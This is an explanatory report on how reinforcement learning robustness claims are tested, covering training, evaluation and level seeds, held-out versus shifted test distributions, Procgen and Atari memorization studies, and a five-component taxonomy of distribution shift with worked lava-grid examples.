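# Random seeds and distribution shift in claims that reinforcement learning policies are robust

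## What does a random seed change, and what is a distribution shift?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Researchers use it to play video games, control robots and simulated cars, and train language models. Training produces a policy, usually a neural network, that takes an observation and returns an action or a probability for each possible action. Papers often call a policy "robust" or "general", but the tests behind those claims vary widely. Some researchers train again from a new random seed. Others test the policy on new levels from the same level generator, or change the physics, the sensors or the task. How much evidence a good result gives of safety in untested conditions depends on what the test varied.

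### Policies, episodes and levels

The standard model of an RL problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, and its return is the total reward collected, often with later rewards discounted. A learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

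Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, used a small MDP, a 5 by 5 grid with one goal cell and one lava cell. Reaching the goal earns +1, stepping on the lava earns −1, and the episode ends at either cell or after fifty steps. They counted lava as a catastrophe and running out of time as an acceptable failure. In the simplified version used here, the agent starts in the bottom-left corner, the goal is in the top-right corner, and the lava is equally likely to be in any of the nine inner cells. Each move has a one in ten chance of failing, which leaves the agent where it was. The agent observes the whole map.

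Researchers often formalize safety as a constrained MDP, in which each step carries a cost as well as a reward. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays within a budget d. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, set d at 25 for simulated driving. They also counted the share of episodes with a cost above 25 and the share above 100, which they call catastrophes, because the average cost can stay within the budget while single episodes far exceed it. If stepping on lava in the grid costs 1, the expected cost is the probability of ending in the lava. A budget of 0.15 would then allow a policy that walks into the lava every time on one of the nine maps and never on the others, since its expected cost is one ninth, or about 0.11.

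Describing an environment as nine maps already uses a richer model than a plain MDP, called a contextual MDP. Hallak and colleagues introduced it in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2015) as a function that assigns a complete MDP to each value of a context c, where all the MDPs share the same states and actions. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Kirk, Zhang and colleagues added a probability distribution p(c), from which each episode draws its context. The context stays fixed until the episode ends. It can be a vector of physical parameters, an identifier, or the number from which a generator builds a map, and it can determine the starting state, the dynamics, the appearance of the scene or the reward. In the survey's example of medical treatment, each patient is a context because patients react differently to the same drug. From here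 on, this report calls each context a "level", whether it is a patient or a game map.

A policy may or may not receive c as an input. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this formalism to describe the common case in which policies must handle any level without being told which one it is. In the lava grid, c is the cell that holds the lava, and the map shows this cell.

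Write f(c) for the probability that a given policy ends in catastrophe on level c. Its overall catastrophe rate is the average of f(c) over levels, weighted by p(c):

F(p) = Σ p(c) f(c)

The rate belongs to a pair, one policy and one distribution of levels. Change either and the number may change.

### Three kinds of seed

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. The same seed gives the same sequence of numbers, which makes experiments repeatable. At least three parts of an RL experiment use these numbers.

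The training seed fixes the randomness in one training run, such as the network's initial weights and the exploratory actions, so changing it produces a new policy. The evaluation seed fixes the randomness in test episodes, when the policy is no longer learning. Changing it exposes the same policy to different chance events, such as which moves fail in the grid. The level seed is the number a generator uses to build one level. In ProcGen, a widely used suite of generated arcade games, it completely determines the layout, so changing it puts the same policy in a new layout.

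"Tested on unseen seeds" can therefore describe three different experiments, and the software makes them harder to tell apart. In Gymnasium, the standard programming interface for RL environments, the user passes one number to the reset function to seed the environment's random generator. The effect of that number depends on the environment. *ForceHarness* (2026), a robotics study, uses a level seed, which fixes the layout and a hidden variable of the task. The study used seeds 9100 to 9119 for its main test and 9000 to 9019 for development, and never tuned on a test seed. Gymnasium's simulated one-legged hopping robot starts in a fixed upright pose plus a little uniform noise, so a new seed changes only its starting state, and only slightly.

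That difference matters for a safety claim in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025). The study trained several simulated robots, including a hopper, to move under a speed limit, then tested them on ten "unseen random seeds" and presented the result as performance under "various unknown conditions". Its description of the test does not specify what the new seeds changed. If the seeds were passed to the reset function of an environment like the one above, the robot, floor and speed limit were the same as in training, and only the starting posture differed slightly.

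A new index may even select a scenario already used in training. Tetteh and Fleming trained their driving policies on a pool of 10,000 scenarios and evaluated them on indices 10,000 to 10,049. The procedure divides the requested index by the pool size and keeps the remainder, so index 10,000 returns scenario 0 and all fifty test scenarios lie inside the training pool. They discovered this and labelled the results in-distribution. The same simulator can also draw new traffic at every reset, independently of the scenario index, so two episodes can have the same map but different cars. They had to fix the traffic to make the test repeatable.

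Some studies deliberately use the same seed for training and evaluation. In *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026), one seed controls the initial weights, the sampling of training data and the randomness of the evaluation. The spread over its five seeds combines differences between policies with random variation in the evaluation, and readers cannot separate the two from the summary alone.

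In this report, random events during an episode on a fixed level belong to the evaluation seed. This follows the convention of Kirk and colleagues, who considered treating every random event as part of the level, which would make each evaluation seed its own context. They decided against it because nobody can choose the outcomes of chance events outside a simulator.

### Held-out tests and shifted tests

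In a held-out test, the tester trains a policy on some levels drawn from a distribution p(c), then runs it on other levels drawn from the same distribution. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) requires the training and test sets to be disjoint but lets their ranges overlap. For example, a robot trained at friction values of 0.5 and 0.7 could be tested at 0.6.

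The usual ProcGen protocol trains on 200 fixed levels and tests on levels drawn from the full set, so strictly speaking the two distributions differ. But the 200 levels are a random sample from the full set, just as the training data in ordinary machine learning are a sample from a population. The test measures how well the policy generalizes from a sample to the population it came from, so it counts as a held-out test.

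Such a test is harder when the levels differ more from one another. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a study of RL on language models, models trained on a benchmark's training questions and models trained directly on its test questions did almost equally well on the test. The study concluded that "unseen" is too weak a criterion for generalization. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues found that an agent trained with a standard algorithm on 1,000 grids still walked into lava on new ones.

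*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) defines a shift as a change in the functions that generate the interaction, regardless of how the resulting data look. In its example, obstacles move one cell at every step under a fixed rule. The scene changes at each step, but there is no shift because the rule stays the same. There would be a shift if the obstacles began to move randomly or two cells at a time. The change can be in any of five components, from the starting state to the reward, which a later section covers one at a time.

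When p(c) changes, it matters a great deal whether the new distribution q(c) only reweights levels that the old generator could already make or includes levels that it never could. Under reweighting, the values f(c) stay the same, so the new catastrophe rate cannot exceed the worst f(c) among the old levels, and a tester who has measured f(c) for each level can compute the new rate without running another episode. The rate can still rise sharply. For example, a policy that always fails when the lava is in the centre and never otherwise has a catastrophe rate of 11% when all nine cells are equally likely, and 50% when the lava is in the centre half the time.

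For levels outside the old set, f(c) is unknown and cannot be calculated by reweighting old results. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) defines its out-of-distribution setting as one where the training and test distributions have different supports, the support being the set of levels that have any chance of appearing. In this report, "out of distribution" also covers reweighting, but the two cases need separate evidence.

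The range of conditions covered in training is also easy to misjudge. Kirk and colleagues describe training in which friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 uses values that each occurred in training, but never together. Someone who checks each parameter's range separately would wrongly conclude that the test falls within the training distribution.

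### Five changes to the lava grid

Suppose training on the grid has produced a policy that ignores the lava and goes up to the top row, then right to the goal. The lava is always in an inner cell, so this route along the edge is safe on all nine levels, and no route is shorter than its eight moves. The training reward therefore doesn't penalize the policy for ignoring the lava.

| What varies | In the grid | Did the distribution change? | Lava rate |
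|---|---|---|---|
| Training seed | A new run, which may learn another route | No, but the policy is new | Depends on the new policy |
| Draws of the action noise (evaluation seed) | Different moves fail, still one in ten | No | 0% |
| Lava position, same rule (level seed) | Another of the nine inner cells | No | 0% |
| Rule that places the lava, old levels only | Centre cell half the time | Yes, by reweighting | 0% |
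| Rule that places the lava, new levels | Any edge cell except start and goal | Yes, with levels the old rule never made | 50% |
| Effect of a move | A failed move slides the agent one cell to the right of its heading | Yes, in the dynamics | About 13% |

The figure is 50% because the new rule allows the lava in fourteen edge cells, and the route crosses seven of them. In the last row of the table, the lava is back in the inner cells, as under the original rule, but a failed move can now push the agent from the edge towards the lava. Averaged over the nine possible lava positions, about 13 episodes in 100 end in the lava.

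The policy had a perfect record before those last two changes. A thousand more evaluation seeds would only have added a thousand safe episodes. Held-out levels would not have exposed the fault either, because every level the old rule can produce leaves the edge free.

A shift also need not harm the policy. If three moves in ten leave the agent where it is, instead of one in ten, the dynamics have changed. Wibowo and colleagues likewise class added action noise as a change in dynamics. The edge-walking policy still arrives, but takes longer. Its survival under that shift would be a true result, but would not show what happens when there is lava on the edge.

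### Claims about an algorithm and claims about a policy

The training-seed row of the table has no number because it concerns the training algorithm rather than one trained policy. Evidence for how a particular policy behaves under a stated distribution comes from running it with frozen weights for many episodes on many levels. A claim about what kind of policy an algorithm tends to produce needs evidence from many training runs.

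Suppose ten training seeds on the lava grid produce eight policies that walk along the edge and two that look for the lava and steer around it. All ten perform perfectly under the original rule. With lava on the edge, the eight fail half the time and the two never fail, so the average failure rate is 40%. That is a fair estimate for the algorithm, but none of the ten policies has a 40% failure rate. The average and spread are useful for choosing a training method, but someone about to switch on one robot needs to know which of the ten policies it runs.

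Published results often contain both kinds of evidence. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained each method with ten seeds, selected one saved version of the network per seed, and played 1,000 episodes with each. The 10,000 episodes per method therefore come from only ten policies. A pooled safety rate of 99% could mean that all ten policies fail once in a hundred episodes, or that nine never fail and one fails in every tenth episode. The paper also reports the lowest safety rate among the seeds, which would be 99% in the first case and 90% in the second.

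Testing one policy repeatedly does not provide evidence about the algorithm that trained it. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, evaluated each trained network on three draws of levels and averaged the results into a single value per run, because the three share the same weights. Results can vary considerably between training runs. Tetteh and Fleming trained two sets of driving policies with the same effective configuration, and on the four training seeds that both sets had in common, the catastrophe rates differed by 11.5 percentage points. That difference is nearly as large as the 12.2-point improvement they report for their method in that environment.

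A claim about a trained policy has to include how the policy picks its actions. A network that outputs action probabilities can either sample from them or always take the most probable action. On held-out levels of the ProcGen game miner, Keshari measured an average return of 5.93 with sampling and 0.60 with the most probable action, using the same weights. Purely random play scored 1.17.

Every test in the table measures a rate for some policy under some distribution, but a claim that a policy is safe elsewhere is about a distribution that nobody sampled. Which of these tests can support such a claim, and does the claim then hold for the policy tested or only for the method that produced it?

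## What does testing on new seeds or newly generated levels show?

The least demanding robustness test keeps the training environment and only adds randomness to the test episodes. This kind of test is well studied on Atari games. The Arcade Learning Environment, the standard interface to Atari 2600 games, was originally deterministic. Each game began in the same state, and the same actions always led to the same outcome. An agent could score well by finding one good sequence of actions and repeating it, without learning to respond to the screen.

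### Replaying a memorized game

In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) tested how well an algorithm called the Brute could score by remembering past games. The Brute keeps a tree of every game history it has seen, including all actions and screens since the start. In a deterministic game, a single visit to a branch shows exactly where it leads. The algorithm follows the best branch found so far and occasionally tries a random action in case there is a better one. After 50 million frames it averaged 6,909 points in Asterix, about twice the 3,501 of DQN, the neural network agent usually used as a baseline. It also beat DQN in Space Invaders but lost in the other three games compared.

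One common countermeasure is the no-op start, which makes the agent do nothing for a random number of steps before it plays. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) describes a version with 0 to 30 steps. This defeats a single fixed sequence of actions, because the game is no longer in the state where the sequence begins. The Brute can still succeed because the game remains deterministic once the agent has control, and its tree only has to hold a good sequence for each of at most 31 starting states. In Freeway, the no-ops have no effect. Human starts, in which play begins from a position recorded in a person's game, have the same weakness when the set of positions is fixed.

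Sticky actions defeat replay by making the environment sometimes ignore the agent's new action and repeat the previous one. This happens with a fixed probability at every step, and Machado and colleagues recommended 0.25. A memorized sequence soon stops matching the state of the game. If it contains twenty changes of action, the chance that all twenty happen on time is 0.75 to the power of 20, or about 0.3%. An agent that responds to the screen can correct for a late move. With sticky actions, the Brute's score in Asterix fell from 6,909 to 308, while DQN's fell only from 3,501 to 3,123.

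None of these measures tests the agent in a new environment, because the maps, enemies and scoring rules stay the same. If the agent also trained with sticky actions, as Machado and colleagues advised, the randomly repeated actions are part of the nominal environment, and each test episode is another evaluation seed. A good score shows that the agent isn't just replaying a fixed sequence of actions, but it doesn't show whether the agent has learned to play or only what to do at each point of one familiar game.

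### States outside the agent's usual route

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) sorted the states of a single Atari game by whether and how a trained agent could reach them. On-policy states are those the agent encounters when it plays from the normal start. Off-policy states are those the agent doesn't encounter but a different policy could reach from the same start. Unreachable states are those that no sequence of actions from that start can produce, although the rules of the game still apply to them. No-op starts, human starts and sticky actions can only produce reachable states.

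The game was Amidar, in which the player earns points for covering each stretch of track for the first time and dies on contact with any of five enemies. To produce off-policy states, the experimenters had the agent take over games begun by humans or other trained agents, or resume play after making 10 or 20 random moves itself. To produce unreachable states, they rebuilt the game so they could edit it before play began. They filled in one to four stretches of track, added a stretch, removed enemies, moved one enemy along its path, or changed where the player started.

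None of these edits was adversarial, and some should have made the game easier. Filling in a single stretch of track, for example, brought the level closer to completion but cut the agent's reward by about 90%. When stretches were filled in or the starting position changed, the agent mostly stood still and often died without covering any track. It also consistently overestimated how well it would do from off-policy and unreachable states, so its value estimates didn't indicate that it would do badly.

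A low score after an edit could just mean that the edited game is harder. To check this, Witty and colleagues trained a separate agent on each edited version. The agent trained with random starting positions earned 90% of the original agent's normal reward, and the one trained with filled stretches earned 77%, so both versions were still quite playable. The agent trained with enemies removed earned only 14%, so a low score under that edit is weak evidence of poor generalization.

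More varied training helped more than longer training or a smaller network. An agent whose training episodes each began with 50 random actions scored almost twice as high as the baseline from human starts and on all the edited boards. These results cover only one game and one family of networks, but the baseline policy failed very close to the route it usually played well, and its score from the normal start did not reveal this.

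### How many levels does it take?

A level generator can produce billions of variants of a game, enough for large and separate sets of training and test levels, while editing the game by hand produces a few.

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels of their simplest kind of small maze, then tested them on levels generated from a separate pool of seeds. The agent collects objects with positive rewards and avoids objects with negative ones, and can earn at most 2.1 per level. The best agents with convolutional networks earned the full 2.1 in training regardless of the number of training levels, but on the test levels they averaged −0.1 after 10 training levels, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000.

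They also built training levels with nothing general to learn. The sign of each object's reward had a 50% chance of being flipped, set by the level seed, so agents could do well only by memorizing each maze. With 1,000 such levels, the agents still averaged 2.0 in training, but they averaged −0.1 on test levels with normal rewards.

Sticky actions, which expose the Brute, fail to expose a neural network that has memorized its levels. Zhang and colleagues also took agents that did badly on new mazes and retested them on their training mazes with sticky actions, random starting positions or both. The scores stayed high. A repeated move displaced the agent only slightly, and the network could handle the displacement even though it had never trained with one.

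Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) ran a larger experiment of the same kind in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, using CoinRun, a simple platform game they designed for the purpose. The agent starts at the far left and gets a reward only for reaching a coin at the far right, and any collision with an obstacle kills it. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, plus one agent that got a new level in every episode and saw about two million. They tested the agents on levels from the same generator. They repeated everything five times with newly drawn training levels and based each score on 10,000 episodes. They also used a second game, RandomMazes, in which the agent has to find the goal of a maze while seeing only the cells around it.

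| Training levels | CoinRun, training | CoinRun, test | RandomMazes, training | RandomMazes, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% | 92.1% | 68.1% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 87.5% |
| 128,000 | – | – | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.4% |

The figures are the share of levels solved. The CoinRun results are for the stronger of the two network designs tested, and the maze results are for the same design with added memory. The gap closes in both games, but the mazes need about ten times as many levels, so the number of levels needed depends on the game.

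Random actions were more useful in training than as a test. On 500 CoinRun levels, replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones during training improved its test score more than any of the standard methods against overfitting that Cobbe and colleagues tried. In the mazes, random starts and sticky actions during training helped only a little. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) also found overfitting outside games, in continuous control. It was more marked when the agent's observations were natural images.

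Procgen extended the CoinRun design to 16 games. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and found strong overfitting to the small sets in almost every game. Some games needed as many as 10,000 levels before the gap between training and test performance closed. Because that experiment takes so much computation, they recommended training on just 500 levels at the hard setting or 200 at the easy one, then testing on the full distribution. They chose 500 because it is near the point where generalization begins, so a large gap under this protocol is partly a result of its design.

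They also imitated the Atari set-up by training agents on levels in a fixed order, where an agent reached the next level only by solving the current one. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels. Testing the same agents on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

### What the held-out score bounds

Suppose a tester freezes a policy, draws n levels independently from the generator and plays each level once. Call the observed share of failures F̂. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent outcomes, then gives

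|F̂ − F(p)| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

with probability at least 1 − δ, where F(p) is the true failure rate under the generator's distribution p. With 10,000 levels and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points. This is the guarantee that a test set gives in supervised learning, and it requires no knowledge of how the network works. It does require that nobody used the test levels to choose the policy, for example by keeping the saved version that scored best on them.

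The guarantee covers p and no other distribution: the edge-walking policy in the lava grid would pass such a test for any n.

Even under p, the generalization gap is a poor substitute for the failure rate. With unlimited training levels, Cobbe and colleagues' smaller CoinRun network solved 90.9% of training levels and 90.0% of test levels. The gap was only 0.9 percentage points, but the agent still failed one test level in ten. The score also treats deaths and timeouts alike, although only a death would be a catastrophe in a safety study. Very low failure rates are hard to interpret because some levels may be unsolvable. Procgen's designers believe that more than 99% of the levels in each game can be solved, but they do not guarantee that all of them can.

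### Procgen results in 2025 and 2026

Those numbers are from 2018 and 2019, but researchers still use almost the same protocol. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains on the first 200 levels of each game and tests on an unlimited set of levels numbered 200 and up. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) also trains on 200 levels and reports a significant improvement on unseen ones. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) trains on 500 hard levels and reports that a penalty favouring simpler networks improves generalization in all four games it covers. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) rebuilds all 16 games with sharper images and keeps the split between training and test levels.

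Scores on newly generated levels have risen. In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, Jesson and Jiang (2024) reduced the optimality gap, the average shortfall from a top normalized score of 1, from 0.58 to 0.36 by using larger networks that process several successive frames at once. This result matched or beat the best methods of the time. The remaining gap is still large, given that the test levels come from the same generator as the training levels.

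Agents may have generalized very little in heist, a game in which the player collects keys to reach a gem. Keshari trained agents on it and compared their returns with those of random play on the same levels. After 25 million steps, the agents averaged 6.94 on the training levels, where random play earned 3.54. On held-out levels they averaged 3.00, and random play earned 3.15. The held-out score was indistinguishable from chance, which a reader could not tell from the gap of 3.94 between training and held-out returns alone. These agents had a small computing budget, but the heist test curve in the original Procgen study also ends near 2.

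Keshari also audited the released code of twelve Procgen projects. Eleven of them test on held-out levels. In six of those, the test score is a running average collected during training, so it mixes successive versions of the policy. Such a score can help compare algorithms, but it doesn't measure any policy that someone could deploy. Results also depend on which test levels are drawn. When Keshari compared the held-out scores of two network designs on heist, the p-value ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 over three draws of levels, with the same trained networks each time.

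### Choosing the training levels

The size of the gap also depends on which levels the agent practises on, and how often. Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning*, start from a bound that earlier work had derived:

gap ≤ √( 2D² × MI / |L| )

Here |L| is the number of training levels, and D is the width of the range that contains all expected returns. MI is the mutual information between the policy and the identity of the training levels, summed over levels. Roughly, it measures how much the agent's internal state reveals about which level it is in. If the agent cannot tell its training levels apart, it cannot learn a separate behavior for each, so the gap must be small.

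Their example is a maze where the agent sees only the neighbouring cells. In most levels a trail of pale green tiles leads to the goal, and one training level also has a shortcut. An agent that recognizes this level from its first view can learn to take the shortcut. If a new level begins with the same view, the agent tries a shortcut that isn't there, when following the trail would have led it to the goal.

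Garcin and colleagues compared ways of choosing which level an agent practises on next, using 200 Procgen training levels. One existing method favours levels where the agent still predicts its own return poorly. Compared with uniform sampling, it raised test scores more than training scores, which narrowed the gap between them. They explain that an agent can predict its return perfectly on every level only by recognizing each one, so very accurate predictions on a level may mean the agent has started to memorize it. They also tried choosing levels to directly reduce the mutual information between the agent's internal representation and the training levels. This produced the smallest gap but hurt training performance so much that the method was worse overall, so ranking the methods by gap alone would have favoured the wrong one.

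Generating additional training levels can make generalization worse. Methods that generated levels during training reduced the mutual information further, but they also moved the training distribution away from the target distribution. The agents learned to solve levels that didn't fit the target task and did worse on held-out levels that did. Because the held-out levels in such a study come from the target distribution and the training levels don't, the test also includes a distribution shift, which the term "held-out" doesn't indicate. Garcin and colleagues got better results by training a generative model on the original levels and drawing new ones from it, which kept the two distributions close. Returns on held-out levels were 1.25 times those of the next best method.

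### Which factor changed?

Kirk and colleagues object to relying on generators alone. In a purely generated environment, the researcher controls only the seed, which determines everything else about the level, so the only design choice is how many levels to train on: one, a small set, or all except a few held-out seeds. They consider the last option a weak test of generalization because it mainly rules out memorization. They still recommend it as the default for all of RL, because the older habit was to test on the training environment itself.

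This lack of control makes a policy's failures hard to explain. If a CoinRun agent dies on 5% of new levels, the cause could be longer levels, more frequent obstacles, an unfamiliar background or some combination, and testing on new seeds doesn't show which. New seeds also can't vary anything the generator keeps fixed. The coin is always at the far right, so no number of new levels can distinguish an agent that has learned to reach the coin from one that has just learned to run right.

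Kirk and colleagues would prefer environments in which the researcher sets each factor directly, which would allow three kinds of test. Suppose a CoinRun agent trains on short levels with any number of obstacles and on long levels with few. New levels within those ranges test interpolation. Long levels with many obstacles test new combinations of familiar values. Levels longer than any in training test extrapolation. Kirk and colleagues expect difficulty to rise in roughly that order, and to be greatest when the new value belongs to an unordered category, such as a new type of enemy. They consider extrapolation unlikely to succeed with standard methods, because nothing in training determines what the policy does at values that training did not include.

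They prefer a mixture, in which a generator fills in the details while the researcher controls the main factors. *C-Procgen* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2023) has since added this kind of control to Procgen. It provides more than 200 game contexts across the 16 games and lets researchers change settings that range from the game's mechanics to the agent's attributes. The standard protocol uses the original version, in which researchers can still control only the seed.

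Supporters of generators reply, first, that generated levels cover a broader range of variation. A researcher who varies factors one at a time tests only the factors that came to mind, while Cobbe and colleagues gave the Procgen generators as much freedom as each game's design allowed, so that a successful agent has to cope with every kind of variation together. *DiscoGen* (2026) similarly argues that agents that train on a distribution of levels learn to handle the distribution instead of fitting the particular levels they saw. The report on a 2020 Procgen competition, *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), goes further and reserves the term "true generalization" for this ability, in contrast to robustness under domain shift. That choice of words doesn't settle whether a safety claim needs this kind of generalization or robustness under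 domain shift.

Another argument for testing on new seeds is that it takes little compute. Procgen games run at thousands of steps per second on one processor core, and every new seed gives a test level that nobody could have tuned on. A tester who logs the result for each seed can also label the levels later, for instance by length or number of obstacles, and then reweight the old results, as in the lava grid. Kirk and colleagues point out that this labeling takes work.

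Testing on newly generated levels is most informative when a policy fails. A failure rate of one in ten on new levels from the policy's own training generator is enough to refute a broad claim of reliability, and nobody has to construct a shift or argue about whether it is realistic. Success is much weaker evidence. In the classification of Kirk and colleagues, Procgen levels differ in their starting states and appearance but share the same dynamics and reward rules, so a policy can pass a million of them without being tested under different physics.

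## What does testing under changed dynamics, sensors or actions show?

Experimenters can test a policy under different physics by changing the simulator's parameters, such as a robot's mass or the friction in its joints. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) did this in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* for six standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and making a one-legged robot hop forward. Each task has two or three adjustable parameters and comes in three versions. In the default version, the parameters keep their usual values. In the random version, every episode draws each parameter from an interval around the default. In the extreme version, each parameter comes from just outside that interval, on either side. For example, the hopping robot's motor power is 0.75 by default, between 0.60 and 0.90 in the random version, and either 0.40 to 0.60 or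 0.90 to 1.10 in the extreme version.

Training on each of the three versions (default, random and extreme) and testing on each gives nine pairings. Packer and colleagues call training and testing on the random version "interpolation", which is a held-out test without a distribution shift. Their "extrapolation" score is the geometric mean of the results from three pairings that involve a shift: default to random, default to extreme, and random to extreme.

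They compared two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO, with two methods built for generalization. EPOpt runs 100 episodes under randomly drawn physics and, after a warm-up, learns only from the 10 with the lowest rewards. RL² gives the network a memory that lasts for two episodes under the same physics, so it can infer the physics and adapt.

| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
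| A2C | 78% | 77% | 64% |
| PPO | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85% | 85% | 59% |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2% | 8% | 2% |
| RL² with A2C | 46% | 46% | 34% |
| RL² with PPO | 22% | 30% | 21% |

The figures are success rates averaged over the six tasks and five runs. RL² uses a recurrent network, and the other rows use a simpler network without memory. EPOpt improved PPO on the three tasks with continuous actions and made it worse on the other three. Combined with A2C, it mostly failed to learn even the default task. RL² was hard to train, but the recurrent network may be part of the reason, since plain PPO with a recurrent network also reached only 27% on the default tasks. Plain A2C had the highest extrapolation score, but its lead over EPOpt with PPO is smaller than the spread between EPOpt's runs.

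The averages hide large differences between tasks. On the hopping robot, PPO succeeded in 86% of default episodes, 40% of interpolation episodes and 10% of extrapolation episodes. Two of the three extrapolation pairings test a policy trained under one fixed physics setting, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a policy trained under varied physics did badly. The extreme version also moves all the parameters outside their intervals at once, so the test can't show which one caused a failure.

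A2C and PPO were level on the default tasks but 15 points apart in extrapolation. In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) showed more generally that picking algorithms and network designs by their training return, as researchers usually did at the time, leads to the wrong choice when the goal is generalization. Performance dropped particularly when a policy moved from a deterministic simulator to a noisy one, or when the robot's mass changed. They also separated noise that changes at every step, such as a gust of wind, from lasting differences between environments, such as a worn motor or a new camera.

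### Five components of one step

Zhao and colleagues covered the starting state, sensors, motors and physics. The classification that Wibowo and colleagues proposed in 2026 adds the reward and the way the policy itself runs. It starts from the joint probability of everything that happens in one step:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

Here s is the state, o the observation, a the action, s′ the next state and r the reward, and the bar means "given". A separate mechanism produces each factor. The factors describe the starting state, the observation mechanism, the policy implementation, the transition dynamics and the reward mechanism. The first factor matters only at the start of an episode, because the transition dynamics produce the later states.

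Wibowo and colleagues changed one component at a time in a 30 by 30 grid, where an agent has to reach a target among obstacles. They made each change after 250 episodes, and the agents kept learning for another 150.

| Component | Change | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent starts on the right side, not at the bottom | 55% | 72% | 59% |
| Observation | Agent's view shifts by one cell in both directions | 44% | 56% | 76% |
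| Policy implementation | Network outputs rounded to fixed steps | 87% | 82% | 81% |
| Transition | Obstacles move one cell per step instead of standing still | 80% | 59% | 46% |
| Reward | Smaller rewards and penalties, but a higher cost per move | 75% | 63% | 68% |

These success rates are averages over five runs after the change. Before the change, DQN succeeded in 96% of episodes, A2C in 81% and PPO in 73%. DQN did best of the three with moving obstacles and worst with the displaced view, and PPO did the opposite. A tester who tried only one of these changes would therefore recommend a different algorithm depending on which change they chose.

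The table mixes the initial drop in performance with what the agents relearned afterwards, so it is weak evidence about a frozen policy. The study's separate measure of the immediate drop doesn't help much, because it compares the success rate just before and just after the change. That rate is a running average over 50 episodes, so one new episode can move it by at most two percentage points.

It makes sense to test each component separately because any factor in the formula can change while the other four stay as they were in training. If a robot copes with a heavier body, its policy has handled new transition dynamics, but every observation still came from the original sensors. The result doesn't measure how the same policy performs with a displaced camera. A policy might cope with both changes, for instance because it keeps correcting its course, but only a second test would show that.

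Two changes can also cancel out in what the agent observes. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. After a shift, it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera shows a mirror image. The agent still sees "left" 70% of the time, so a monitor that checks only how often each observation occurs would not detect the shift. The mirroring can become detectable once the agent moves.

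Wibowo and colleagues sorted the experiments of eleven robustness and adaptation studies by the component they changed. Seven studies changed the starting state, seven changed the dynamics and one changed the reward, with some changing two components. None changed the observation mechanism or the policy implementation. One of the eleven, a 2023 method called CROP, has "distributional-shift robust" in its title, but its experiments only moved holes and rearranged mazes. The selection is illustrative, so it doesn't show how common these omissions are. Changes in implementation can matter, and Keshari's switch from sampled actions to the most probable action in miner seems to be such a change.

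### Published benchmarks, sorted by component

Wibowo and colleagues also reinterpreted the results of two existing benchmarks. RL-ViGen, which Yuan and colleagues published in 2023, tests policies that act on camera images. The following success rates are from its tasks for a simulated robot hand, all under the harder setting of each change.

| Method | In training | New colours | Moving background and lights | New camera view |
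|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGQN | 89% | 32% | 32% | 51% |
| PIE-G | 86% | 60% | 56% | 16% |
| VRL3 | 90% | 0% | 1% | 22% |

All three changes alter what the policy sees, so a paper could call robustness to any of them "visual robustness". In the five-part classification, only the camera view belongs to the observation mechanism. New colours belong to the starting state because they are fixed when the episode begins, and a moving background belongs to the transition dynamics. PIE-G was the best method for the first two changes and the worst for the third.

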